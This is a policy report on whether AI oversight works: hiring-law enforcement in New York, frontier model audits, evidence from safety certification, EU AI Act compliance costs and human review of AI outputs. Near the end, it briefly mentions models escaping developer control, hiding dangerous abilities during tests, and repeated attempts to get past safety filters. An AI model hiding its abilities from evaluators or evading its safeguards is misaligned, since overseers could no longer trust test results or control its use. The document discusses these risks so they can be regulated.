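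In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated them. The comparison may also understate the problem across the city, because it left out companies that had published nothing.

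The Comptroller had in effect back-checked the regulator. The department had a workbook for investigations and could call on the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She also said that it had received few complaints. One possible reason is that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

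The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Relying on complaints makes little sense under this law, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that a tool scored her, let alone whether anyone audited it.

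The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run it for ten months, with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. More staff could help the department find violations it used to miss, but it still cannot make an employer stop using a tool with a ratio of 0.70, because the audit law does not require that.

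Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but drops the compulsory audit. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that employers there will have to give applicants detailed notices from October 2027, while anti-bias testing remains voluntary. This avoids paying for audits that nobody checks, but it leaves applicants to find any bias themselves.

### What a more reliable audit would need

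*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more demanding kind of audit for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if companies adopted the proposal. Most of the design would also suit an audit of a hiring tool, on a smaller scale.

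An auditor needs access to more than the finished product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, records of company decisions and the internal workings of models, and to interview staff, as far as the audit requires. This access can change an auditor's conclusions. When the evaluation group METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, it thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors should also choose their own measures. An auditor of the CV tool who could only check the developer's comparison of men and women would never have examined career breaks.

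Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by making them disclose their financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They only urge people to explore alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing how auditors are paid deserves more emphasis, because auditors there already faced limits on repeat work and the threat of losing their certificates, and still produced false reports.

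Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can rule out. Level 1 audits match the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company provides, and mostly support conclusions about a particular system. Level 2 audits use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

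The CV tool shows why the level matters. One auditor might accept the developer's word that the version it tested is the version customers use, while another might check the release records. Both could report "no significant bias found", and an employer could not tell that the second report deserved more trust. A label would help, provided companies could not award it to themselves.

Companies will resist audits that publish their secrets, so Brundage and colleagues would let them release a redacted report while the board, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full one. They also propose safe harbours for people who audit or research safety in good faith and follow established practice. Without this protection, a researcher who wants to test a hiring tool with 1,000 invented CVs might drop the project for fear of a lawsuit, since the test may breach the tool's terms of use.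 They add that the protection must not leave a gap in liability. A sensible rule would shield the researcher from the developer's claim but leave the developer liable for any discrimination the researcher uncovers. If the safe harbour also covered the developer, a rejected applicant could lose her discrimination case because a researcher had audited the tool.

Audits go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. New York's bias audit remains valid for a year, even if the developer replaces the underlying model the following week.

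### Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois has passed the first state law requiring large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill, SB 315, became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits required from 2028. It is separate from the immunity bill that OpenAI supports.

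How far outside auditors can be relied on will depend heavily on what "independent" means. Under New York's rules, an auditor with no shares in a company and no job there can still depend on it for next year's fee. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, which makes random assignment difficult and makes each developer's business more important to its auditor. If auditors mainly check whether developers follow their own safety policies, a company with weak policies could also pass more easily than one that sometimes falls short of demanding policies.

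A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. It suits models less well, because a developer that releases a new one every two months will release about six between audits. Illinois could partly address this by requiring another review after a major release or a serious incident, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It could also pay a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, to check routinely whether the audits were any good. New York had no routine way to check this for its first two years.

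## Do these measures reduce harm?

Illinois may find in 2028 that every frontier developer has passed its audit and still not know whether the audits prevented any harm. To find out, researchers need to count a harm in the same way at every company and compare companies that have the safeguard with similar ones that don't. They also have to allow for the selection effect, because safer companies are more likely to sign up for safeguards.

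Suppose some factories get a safety certificate, and researchers count injuries per 100 workers in the years before and after:

| Factories | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Uncertified | 6.0 | 5.4 |

In the later years, the injury rate was a third lower in certified factories than in the others. But the certified factories were safer to begin with, and injuries fell everywhere. If the certified factories had improved by 10%, as the others did, their rate would have dropped to 4.5. It dropped to 3.6, which is 20% lower. By this comparison of trends, called difference-in-differences, certification accounts for half of the final gap and the certified factories' lower starting rate accounts for the other half.

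The method assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the certificate. This assumption fails if a factory hires a new safety manager who repairs the machines and also applies for the certificate, because injuries would have fallen anyway. Researchers can match factories by size, industry and past injuries, but they seldom know which factories have a new manager.

### Workplace safety certificates

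Of the standards with a long record of injury data, OHSAS 18001 is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It is a management-system standard for workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 requires procedures, such as identifying hazards and measuring how well controls work, but doesn't set a maximum number of injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Toffel told BSI, a company that sells certification, that they paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared their trends over several years. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated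 20%, and reduced cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%.

This is the best evidence that a process standard can reduce harm. Its main weakness, apart from the new-manager problem, is that the government data come from employers' own records, so a certified workplace that stopped writing down minor injuries would look safer than it was.

Canadian studies mostly agree, but the effects are less consistent. Most provinces and territories have a programme that gives a Certificate of Recognition to employers that pass a voluntary safety audit, and certified employers can pay lower workers' compensation premiums. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 others. Injuries that kept people off work fell 14% more at the certified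 firms. In Ontario, Macpherson et al. found a difference of 28% in a much smaller sample, but no effect in small firms or outside construction. They warn that unmeasured selection may affect even the construction result.

In Alberta, the result depends heavily on which injuries are counted. Disabling injuries, a broader category that also covers cases where the worker returns to lighter duties instead of staying at home, fell only 3% more at the certified firms. So these firms may mainly have become better at finding light work for injured people. The American result is harder to explain this way, because restricted-work cases fell there too.

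*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) followed 1,680 firms participating in an Ontario programme and found no statistically significant overall effect on lost-time injuries. When COVID-19 claims were excluded, injuries were 9% lower among firms that joined in the first few months and 11% lower among those that joined in the following year. Excluding those claims seems fair, since the programme wasn't designed to prevent viral infections. But even then, healthcare firms showed no benefit, and a study that splits its results by industry, firm size and year will produce some differences by chance.

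Other studies found little or no effect. Ghahramani and Summala (2017), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001*, compared three certified manufacturers in Iran with three uncertified ones. At one certified company, injuries fell from an average of about 16 per 100 employees a year to about 5, but they had been falling before certification. Injury rates at the other two hardly changed. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that departments did not report every injury, perhaps deliberately after certification. This study deserves much less weight than the American one because it covered only six companies. Its margin of error runs from a fall of almost 80% to a nearly sevenfold rise, so its result is compatible with a 20% fall.

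A large sample doesn't fix a poor comparison. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms. Certified firms reported somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but nearly 13 times as many deaths. Certification was more common in dangerous sectors, which made certified firms look worse, and it almost certainly did not cause the extra deaths. This result is compatible with the American finding if dangerous industries seek certificates more often and the safer firms within each industry get them.

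The most worrying result for AI comes from South Korea. *The consequences of ISO 45001* matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones and found differences in how much managers led safety work and workers took part in it, but no significant difference in injuries and deaths. An auditor who checked only the management system would have seen an improvement. As in Iran, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove certification had no effect.

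### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection from malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor checks the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

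In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Clark, said the government could "now prove" that the Cyber Essentials scheme improves security, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. The figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance bundled with the certificate, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a National Cyber Security Centre post by Anne W. IASME, the company that delivers the scheme, also cites the figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). None of the three sources gives the number of policies or claims, or describes the uncertified organisations used for comparison.

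An earlier version of the figure was 80%, based on claims in 2022 by organisations with the same insurance policy. But organisations with the same policy can still differ in how likely they are to claim. One may get the cover free with its certificate, forget about it and never claim, while another may pay for it because it has old computers and expects trouble. The first would claim less often even if the five controls did nothing.

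The controls probably explain part of the gap. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites a technical study in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study by the same lead researcher, covering 20 small and medium-sized businesses, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the weaknesses that applied to those businesses and partly mitigated another 29%. These studies show that the controls block common attacks when an organisation applies them, but not how many certified organisations keep applying them all year or how many would have done so without a certificate. Most certificate holders told DSIT's evaluators that they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway.

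The evaluation did not try to measure whether certification reduced successful attacks, because any one organisation may seldom or never suffer one and may be reluctant to disclose it. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But uncertified organisations were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluation attributed to overconfidence. Certificate holders were more worried about an attack (5.8 out of 10) than uncertified organisations (3.7). If people become more worried as they learn more about security, their confidence is a poor measure of how safe they are.

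The survey also had no good way to correct for selection bias. Certification bodies sent the survey to their own customers, and the evaluators did not match the two groups in detail. The evaluation's conclusion that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes therefore depends mainly on the technical studies and on what certificate holders believe.

Attacks can also lead organisations to adopt controls. DSIT's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five*, which followed the same organisations over time, found that those hit by a damaging incident were later more likely to have improved their adherence to all five controls. Simply comparing organisations' controls with their past incidents might therefore wrongly suggest that controls make attacks more likely.

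### Laws that require a plan

Certification is usually voluntary, so its effect is hard to measure because companies that seek it may already differ from those that don't. Some laws instead require every company of a certain kind to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but let it choose the methods and targets. Scholars call this management-based regulation, and much of Article 9 of the AI Act works this way.

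Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, published a study of this approach in 2007. During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it, though most did not require plants to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes at just over 31,000 plants, some subject to these laws and some not. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants subject to the laws, and those plants were also more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution.

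Plants could not opt out of their state's law, so cleaner plants volunteering cannot explain the result. But states that pass such laws may differ from others, and the plants reported their own releases and did not have to report amounts below a threshold. Bennear also found that the effect faded after about six years. Perhaps plants find the cheap improvements when they write their first plan, and later plans mostly repeat it. If so, a developer's first risk assessment may do more good than its fifth, unless the tool or its use has changed.

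### What the successful cases have in common

Where researchers found an effect, the harm was easy to count. Employers have to record injuries and plants report pounds of chemicals, so both managers and researchers could see whether things were improving.

The evidence for real verification is also good. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that California's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The inspections reduced injuries (by 9.4%, according to a paper by Levine, Toffel and Johnson) and had no detectable effect on employment or wages. Because the choice was random, selection cannot explain these results. The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors also supports verification, although it changed several things at once.

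The case for requiring specific controls is less clear. OHSAS 18001 and the state planning laws let companies choose their own measures, and both seem to have worked. But a management system can be general if the people who use it already know what a good precaution looks like. A company hardly needs a standard to know that it should fit a guard after someone loses a finger in a saw.

Differences among certified firms also suggest that specifics matter. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports on construction firms in British Columbia that had passed the same safety audit. Firms that scored 96% to 100% had clearly different injury rates from those that barely reached the pass mark of 80%, and six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* lists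 them as hazard assessment and control, training and communication, inspections, investigations and reporting, emergency preparedness, and records. Most of these are things people do on site. This does not prove that the six elements prevented injuries, since better-run firms may simply have scored well and had fewer accidents, but it does suggest that a regulator should ask for the score as well as the certificate.

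In cyber security, a company can evidently be certified to a general management standard and still lack measures as basic as prompt updates. DSIT's evaluation included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same general form as OHSAS 18001 but lacks some of the conditions that may have made OHSAS 18001 work. Nobody has to record unfair rejections the way employers record injuries, and the right precaution is often unclear. The 20% fall in injuries therefore cannot serve as an estimate of an AI certificate's effect.

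### What researchers know about AI

There is very little direct evidence. No study seems to have compared the change in harm after ISO/IEC 42001 certification with the trend at similar uncertified companies. The standard dates from December 2023, so there has hardly been time for a study on the scale of the workplace study, which covered about two decades. The NIST framework is slightly older, but it has no certificate, so researchers would have to rely on companies' own reports of whether they follow it.

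Mandatory assessments are no easier to study. Colorado repealed its requirement before it took effect, and the EU's duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027. New York's bias audits have been compulsory since 2023, but the main studies counted how many employers published them and did not measure whether discrimination fell. The study of 480 AI incidents included only failures, so it offers no comparison with companies that avoided harm.

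Even with full access to companies' records, researchers would need a very large sample. Suppose that companies using AI have five serious incidents per 100 firm-years (one firm-year is one company followed for one year), and that a safeguard reduces this to four. If researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and want an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of firm-years they need in each group is roughly

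n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.05 + 0.04) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 7,000

Researchers could follow 1,400 companies with the safeguard and 1,400 without it for five years, and might expect about 280 incidents in the first group and 350 in the second. If incidents were ten times rarer, the study would need ten times as many companies. Workplace injuries are easier to study because a single factory with 200 workers may have ten a year.

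Large effects are much easier to detect. If Cyber Essentials really prevented 92% of insurance claims, and every 100 uncertified firms made five claims a year, a randomised trial with a few hundred firms in each group could probably detect the effect within a year. The government could run such a trial by offering free certification to small firms chosen by lottery.

Better monitoring can also make a safeguard look harmful, because it uncovers harm that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose a safeguard reduces incidents from five to four per 100 firm-years, but companies that have it notice 80% of their incidents while the others notice only half. Companies with the safeguard will record 3.2 incidents per 100 firm-years, and the others will record 2.5. The safeguard would appear to have increased incidents by 28%, when it had prevented a fifth of them. This could easily happen with audit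 trails and continuous risk assessment, since their purpose is to find problems.

For hiring tools, researchers can avoid both problems by testing the tools directly. They could give every tool the same CVs, with and without a career break, and measure the gap in shortlisting rates. If the gap varies between tools with a standard deviation of five percentage points, 44 certified and 44 uncertified tools would be enough to detect an average difference of three points. A regulator could choose by lottery which developers get certified first, and test all the tools before and after that first round. Comparing the two groups would show within a year or two whether certification helps women with career breaks, though it would miss any harm the test CVs didn't cover.

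## Do they reduce the burden of oversight?

Oversight of AI requires developers to pay for compliance, regulators to pay for supervision, and users such as recruiters to read what the tools produce. A measure can reduce the burden on one group and increase it on another. If a regulator accepts certificates instead of inspecting, it saves staff time, but developers have to pay auditors. Better logs can shorten an investigation from weeks to a day, but the developer has to build them and somebody has to read them.

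### What compliance costs a developer

In 2021, the European Commission originally estimated that for a typical AI system costing €170,000 to develop, meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €10,000 at most, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting what a careful company would spend anyway. An outside review of the documentation, where the AI Act requires one, would add €3,000 to €7,500. A deployer would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, or about a tenth of one employee's time.

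Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a much higher figure to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system, but does not explain the calculation. Mills says the range applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and that other systems will cost more. The CV tool is one of those other systems, so the range is a poor guide to its cost.

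The Commission's low figures leave out the cost of a quality management system, which Article 17 requires. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended the omission by saying that most companies making AI already have one. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's cost study, estimates in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, a figure it probably reached by adding a year's maintenance to the highest setup cost. CEPS objected that a company pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and that it pays less for later products.

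That objection is fair, but it applies less to hiring software than to most products. Medical device makers have needed such a system for years, while a ten-person company that ranks CVs may never have had a reason to build one.

Suppose two developers each spend €193,000 on a new system and spread the cost over five years. With maintenance, each pays €110,000 a year. That is 11% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of €1 million, and 0.11% for one with sales of €100 million. Even if the large developer's system costs €330,000 to set up, the developer pays only about 0.14% of its revenue each year.

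Industry figures are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article arguing against the Act, cites a German AI Association study that puts operating costs at €300,000 a year and certification at more than €200,000. The developer of the CV tool can assess its own product, so it doesn't need to pay for certification.

### What the 2026 amendments save

When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were "technical in nature". Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives the calculations. The last column of this table compares each proposal with the final law, as published by the Future of Life Institute.

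| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year | Calculation | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | Keeps a weaker duty to support staff's learning |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million | Sets fixed dates |
| Move supervision of some systems to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | Adopted, with exceptions |
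| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | Adopted |
| End registration of exempt systems | €148,500 | 1,485 companies × €100 | Keeps registration, with two fewer items to fill in |

The first row makes up more than half of the total, even at the top of the range. The €1,000 figure is little more than a guess. In the Commission's survey, 36% of respondents put their extra cost between zero and €10,000, and the Commission chose a low figure because large companies were overrepresented. Since the final law keeps a duty on companies, the real saving will be smaller than the estimate.

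The 34% in the second row comes from the same survey, which asked how much costs would rise without harmonised standards. Three-fifths of respondents gave a range, and the rest gave no figure. The Commission's average comes to 34% only if those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a range, the average is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But that average may be too high, because companies that fear a large increase are probably more likely to give a figure. The survey percentages also suggest that the question had only 15 or 30 respondents, of whom nine or 18 gave a range. The saving also depends on the standards being ready by the new dates.

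The European Commission's estimate for small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, seems to contain a mistake. The Commission starts with 38,000 of them and assumes that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and the high-risk rules cover a tenth of those developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the estimate uses 1,250, which is close to the result if the 41% is left out. On the Commission's assumptions, the saving is about €1 million.

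The most useful change for the small developer paying €110,000 a year is that small and medium-sized companies may now comply with parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked companies. The Commission estimates that this extends the relief to about 7,000 more companies, but it did not estimate how much they would save. If a simplified system cost half as much, it would take 5.5% of the small developer's sales instead of 11%. But the Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts companies can simplify, and the law does not let them lower the level of protection. The savings will have to come from shorter documents and simpler procedures, because the developer still has to test for bias.

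All these figures cover only savings for companies and authorities. The working document acknowledges that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but it does not estimate how much this would harm rejected applicants.

### Can audits replace inspections?

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already share audits through their Medical Device Single Audit Program. An approved auditing organisation checks a manufacturer's quality management system against all five countries' requirements in one visit. The FDA accepts the audit report in place of its own routine inspections, but it still inspects manufacturers when it suspects a problem and before it approves some high-risk devices.

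Suppose each regulator would otherwise inspect a factory for four days every two years, while the shared audit takes four days every year. A manufacturer that sells in all five countries would have four days of visits a year instead of ten. One that sells only in the United States would have four days instead of two, and would have to pay the auditor, so it has little reason to join. Regulators save inspectors' time but spend some of it checking the auditors. The programme shows that regulators are willing to rely on a shared audit for routine checks, but not whether the auditors find as many faults as government inspectors would.

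Inspecting more often does not necessarily help either. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a second experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. They doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose, which suggests that the regulator had some idea which plants were the worst. Half of the plants got less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten.

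The researchers used a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing plants at random. They estimate that inspecting a plant the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. They also found that the regulator knew too little about how much each plant polluted, so better information would have reduced pollution further.

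A certificate could supply some of that information for AI. Suppose an authority supervises 1,000 developers of hiring tools, half of them certified, and can inspect 100 a year. Serious faults affect 4% of the certified developers' tools and 16% of the others. The authority would find about ten faulty tools a year by inspecting developers at random, and about 16 by inspecting only uncertified ones.

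But then it would never learn whether certified developers were still better than the rest. If it spends ten of the 100 inspections on certified developers, chosen at random, it finds about 15 faulty tools a year instead of 16. After five years and 50 of these inspections, it should have found about two faulty tools among certified developers if the certificate is as reliable as it seemed, and about eight if they have become as bad as the rest. That check seems worth finding one fewer faulty tool a year.

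The PIP breast implant scandal shows what can happen without it. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that certified its quality management system, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

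The EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced audits of device manufacturers, and the Commission now wants to target them better. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Cost-savings* (2025) says that notified bodies audit every manufacturer each year, regardless of its risk or record, and that unannounced audits on a fixed schedule have "limited added value for consistently compliant operators". This is a good argument for auditing risky manufacturers more. But PIP would have looked consistently compliant for a decade, so some manufacturers should still be chosen at random for unannounced audits.

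Notified bodies dispute the savings. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, points out in *The EU Commission says this will save €2.1 billion* that all 50 notified bodies together earned about €475 million in 2024, less than a quarter of what the Commission expects to save each year by changing conformity assessment. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because manufacturers also spend staff time preparing for audits and writing reports. Team-NB's members would also lose income from fewer audits. Still, cutting auditors' fees cannot provide most of the saving, because notified bodies earn much less in total than the Commission expects to save.

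### How well people catch AI errors

The third burden falls on the people who review AI outputs, and experiments suggest that they miss many errors.

In 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington published the experiment closest to the CV tool. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and were not hiring for a real employer. Real recruiters may be more careful if they have to work with the person they hire, or less careful if they have 400 CVs to read.

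Training does not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and its error rate was unusually high, but it would be harder to stay alert if only one case in 50 were wrong.

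People are worse at catching an AI system's errors when doing so creates more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some of them to correct any error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Recruiters will probably overrule the CV tool less often if their employer makes them write a justification each time but lets them accept a score with one click.

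An older flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) separates the effect of workload from that of task difficulty. People who only had to watch an automated system caught its failures very efficiently. When they also had two other tasks, they missed many more, especially if the system had been consistently reliable until then. A recruiter who answers emails while approving scores is in much the same position, and the better the tool usually works, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

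### When reviewing a sample is enough

If people review badly when they have too much to read, an employer might do better to give them only a sample. Whether that works depends on how the employer chooses the sample.

Suppose the CV tool makes eight mistakes among 400 applicants and the recruiter has 400 minutes. At one minute per CV, the recruiter can read them all and catches perhaps 30% of the mistakes. At five minutes per CV, the recruiter has time for only 80 CVs but catches 80% of the mistakes among them.

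| What the recruiter reads | Mistakes among those CVs | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 400, for one minute each | 8 | 2.4 |
| 80 chosen at random, for five minutes each | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80 that the monitoring flags, for five minutes each | 5 | 4 |

The catch rates are assumptions, but the ranking is plausible. A random sample can show how often the tool makes mistakes, but it does little for the people affected because it leaves out four-fifths of them. Reviewing a flagged sample can catch more errors than a hurried review of every case, provided that the monitoring is set up to detect the right signs.

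A better rule than flagging CVs that score just below the cut-off is to use the test with altered CVs on real applicants. The system scores each CV that has a career break again with the gap filled, and flags it if the new score would have reached the shortlist. The woman in 140th place scored 61, far below the 78 she needed, so the near-cut-off rule would miss her. With the gap filled, her CV scored 80, so a recruiter would read it. The second scoring takes a little computing time and no human time.

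This still finds only the faults somebody has thought of, so the employer should keep part of the sample random. If the recruiter reads 60 flagged CVs and 20 random ones for each vacancy, 20 vacancies give 400 random checks, about enough to notice if the tool's error rate doubles. The employer also needs complete logs, since a CV that the tool failed to record cannot appear in any sample. Somebody must also have the authority to stop the tool and reopen earlier rejections when the random checks find too many errors.

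Sampling suits decisions that can still be corrected. An employer may be able to invite a wrongly rejected applicant to interview a week later, but a hospital cannot take back a dose of the wrong drug, so a person should check every high-risk prescription however good the logs are. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 of the AI Act requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 has no such rule for hiring tools, so a well-designed sample could form part of the employer's human oversight.

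In London, spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft guidance, so the employer owes the four safeguards to everyone rejected outside the sample. This may still be less work than reading every CV. If 320 applicants fall outside the sample and 5% of them ask for a review, a recruiter has to look properly at 16 cases. At half an hour each, that takes eight hours, compared with 33 hours to read all 400 CVs. The saving is only fair to applicants if the employer tells them clearly that nobody read their CV and makes it easy to ask for a review, because an employer can also keep its workload low by hiding the review request form.

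## What is sufficient for the most capable models?

The harms that regulators fear most from the largest general-purpose AI models include helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping the developer's control. Nobody could count and correct these harms the way an employer can count a CV tool's mistakes and reopen a wrong rejection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI developers may be unable to learn from accidents as airlines and nuclear plants did. Some of the harms could be irreversible. New abilities can appear suddenly, before safeguards for them exist. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during tests. Finally, competition rewards companies that release models quickly.

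A clean record proves little about the risk of rare catastrophes. A regulator would need about 3,000 years of service without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a type of model causes less than one per 1,000 years of service. If the rate were exactly one per 1,000 years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A developer with six models in service would take about 500 years to collect this evidence, and it would probably replace all six within a year or two.

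There is no settled standard for the most capable models, because the harmonised standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Developers have to base their arguments about risk on indirect measurements, usually of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

### How company safety frameworks work

Most leading developers set out that argument in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. The policy usually takes the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". For example, X might be helping someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. The company tests for this by comparing how far volunteers get with the model and with only a search engine. It promises to filter dangerous requests and protect the model from theft if the model makes enough difference.

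This promise doesn't specify how well the filter must work. Two companies could both honestly call their filters robust even if one stops 99% of attempts to get the instructions and the other stops 99.9%. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past the first filter and a 10% chance of getting past the second.

To choose between the filters, a company must decide how much risk it will accept, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a successful attack. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on this point, and all fell below 25%. The frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards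 together. A framework can therefore define precisely when a model triggers its requirements but leave the test for meeting them open-ended.

### What the EU Code of Practice adds

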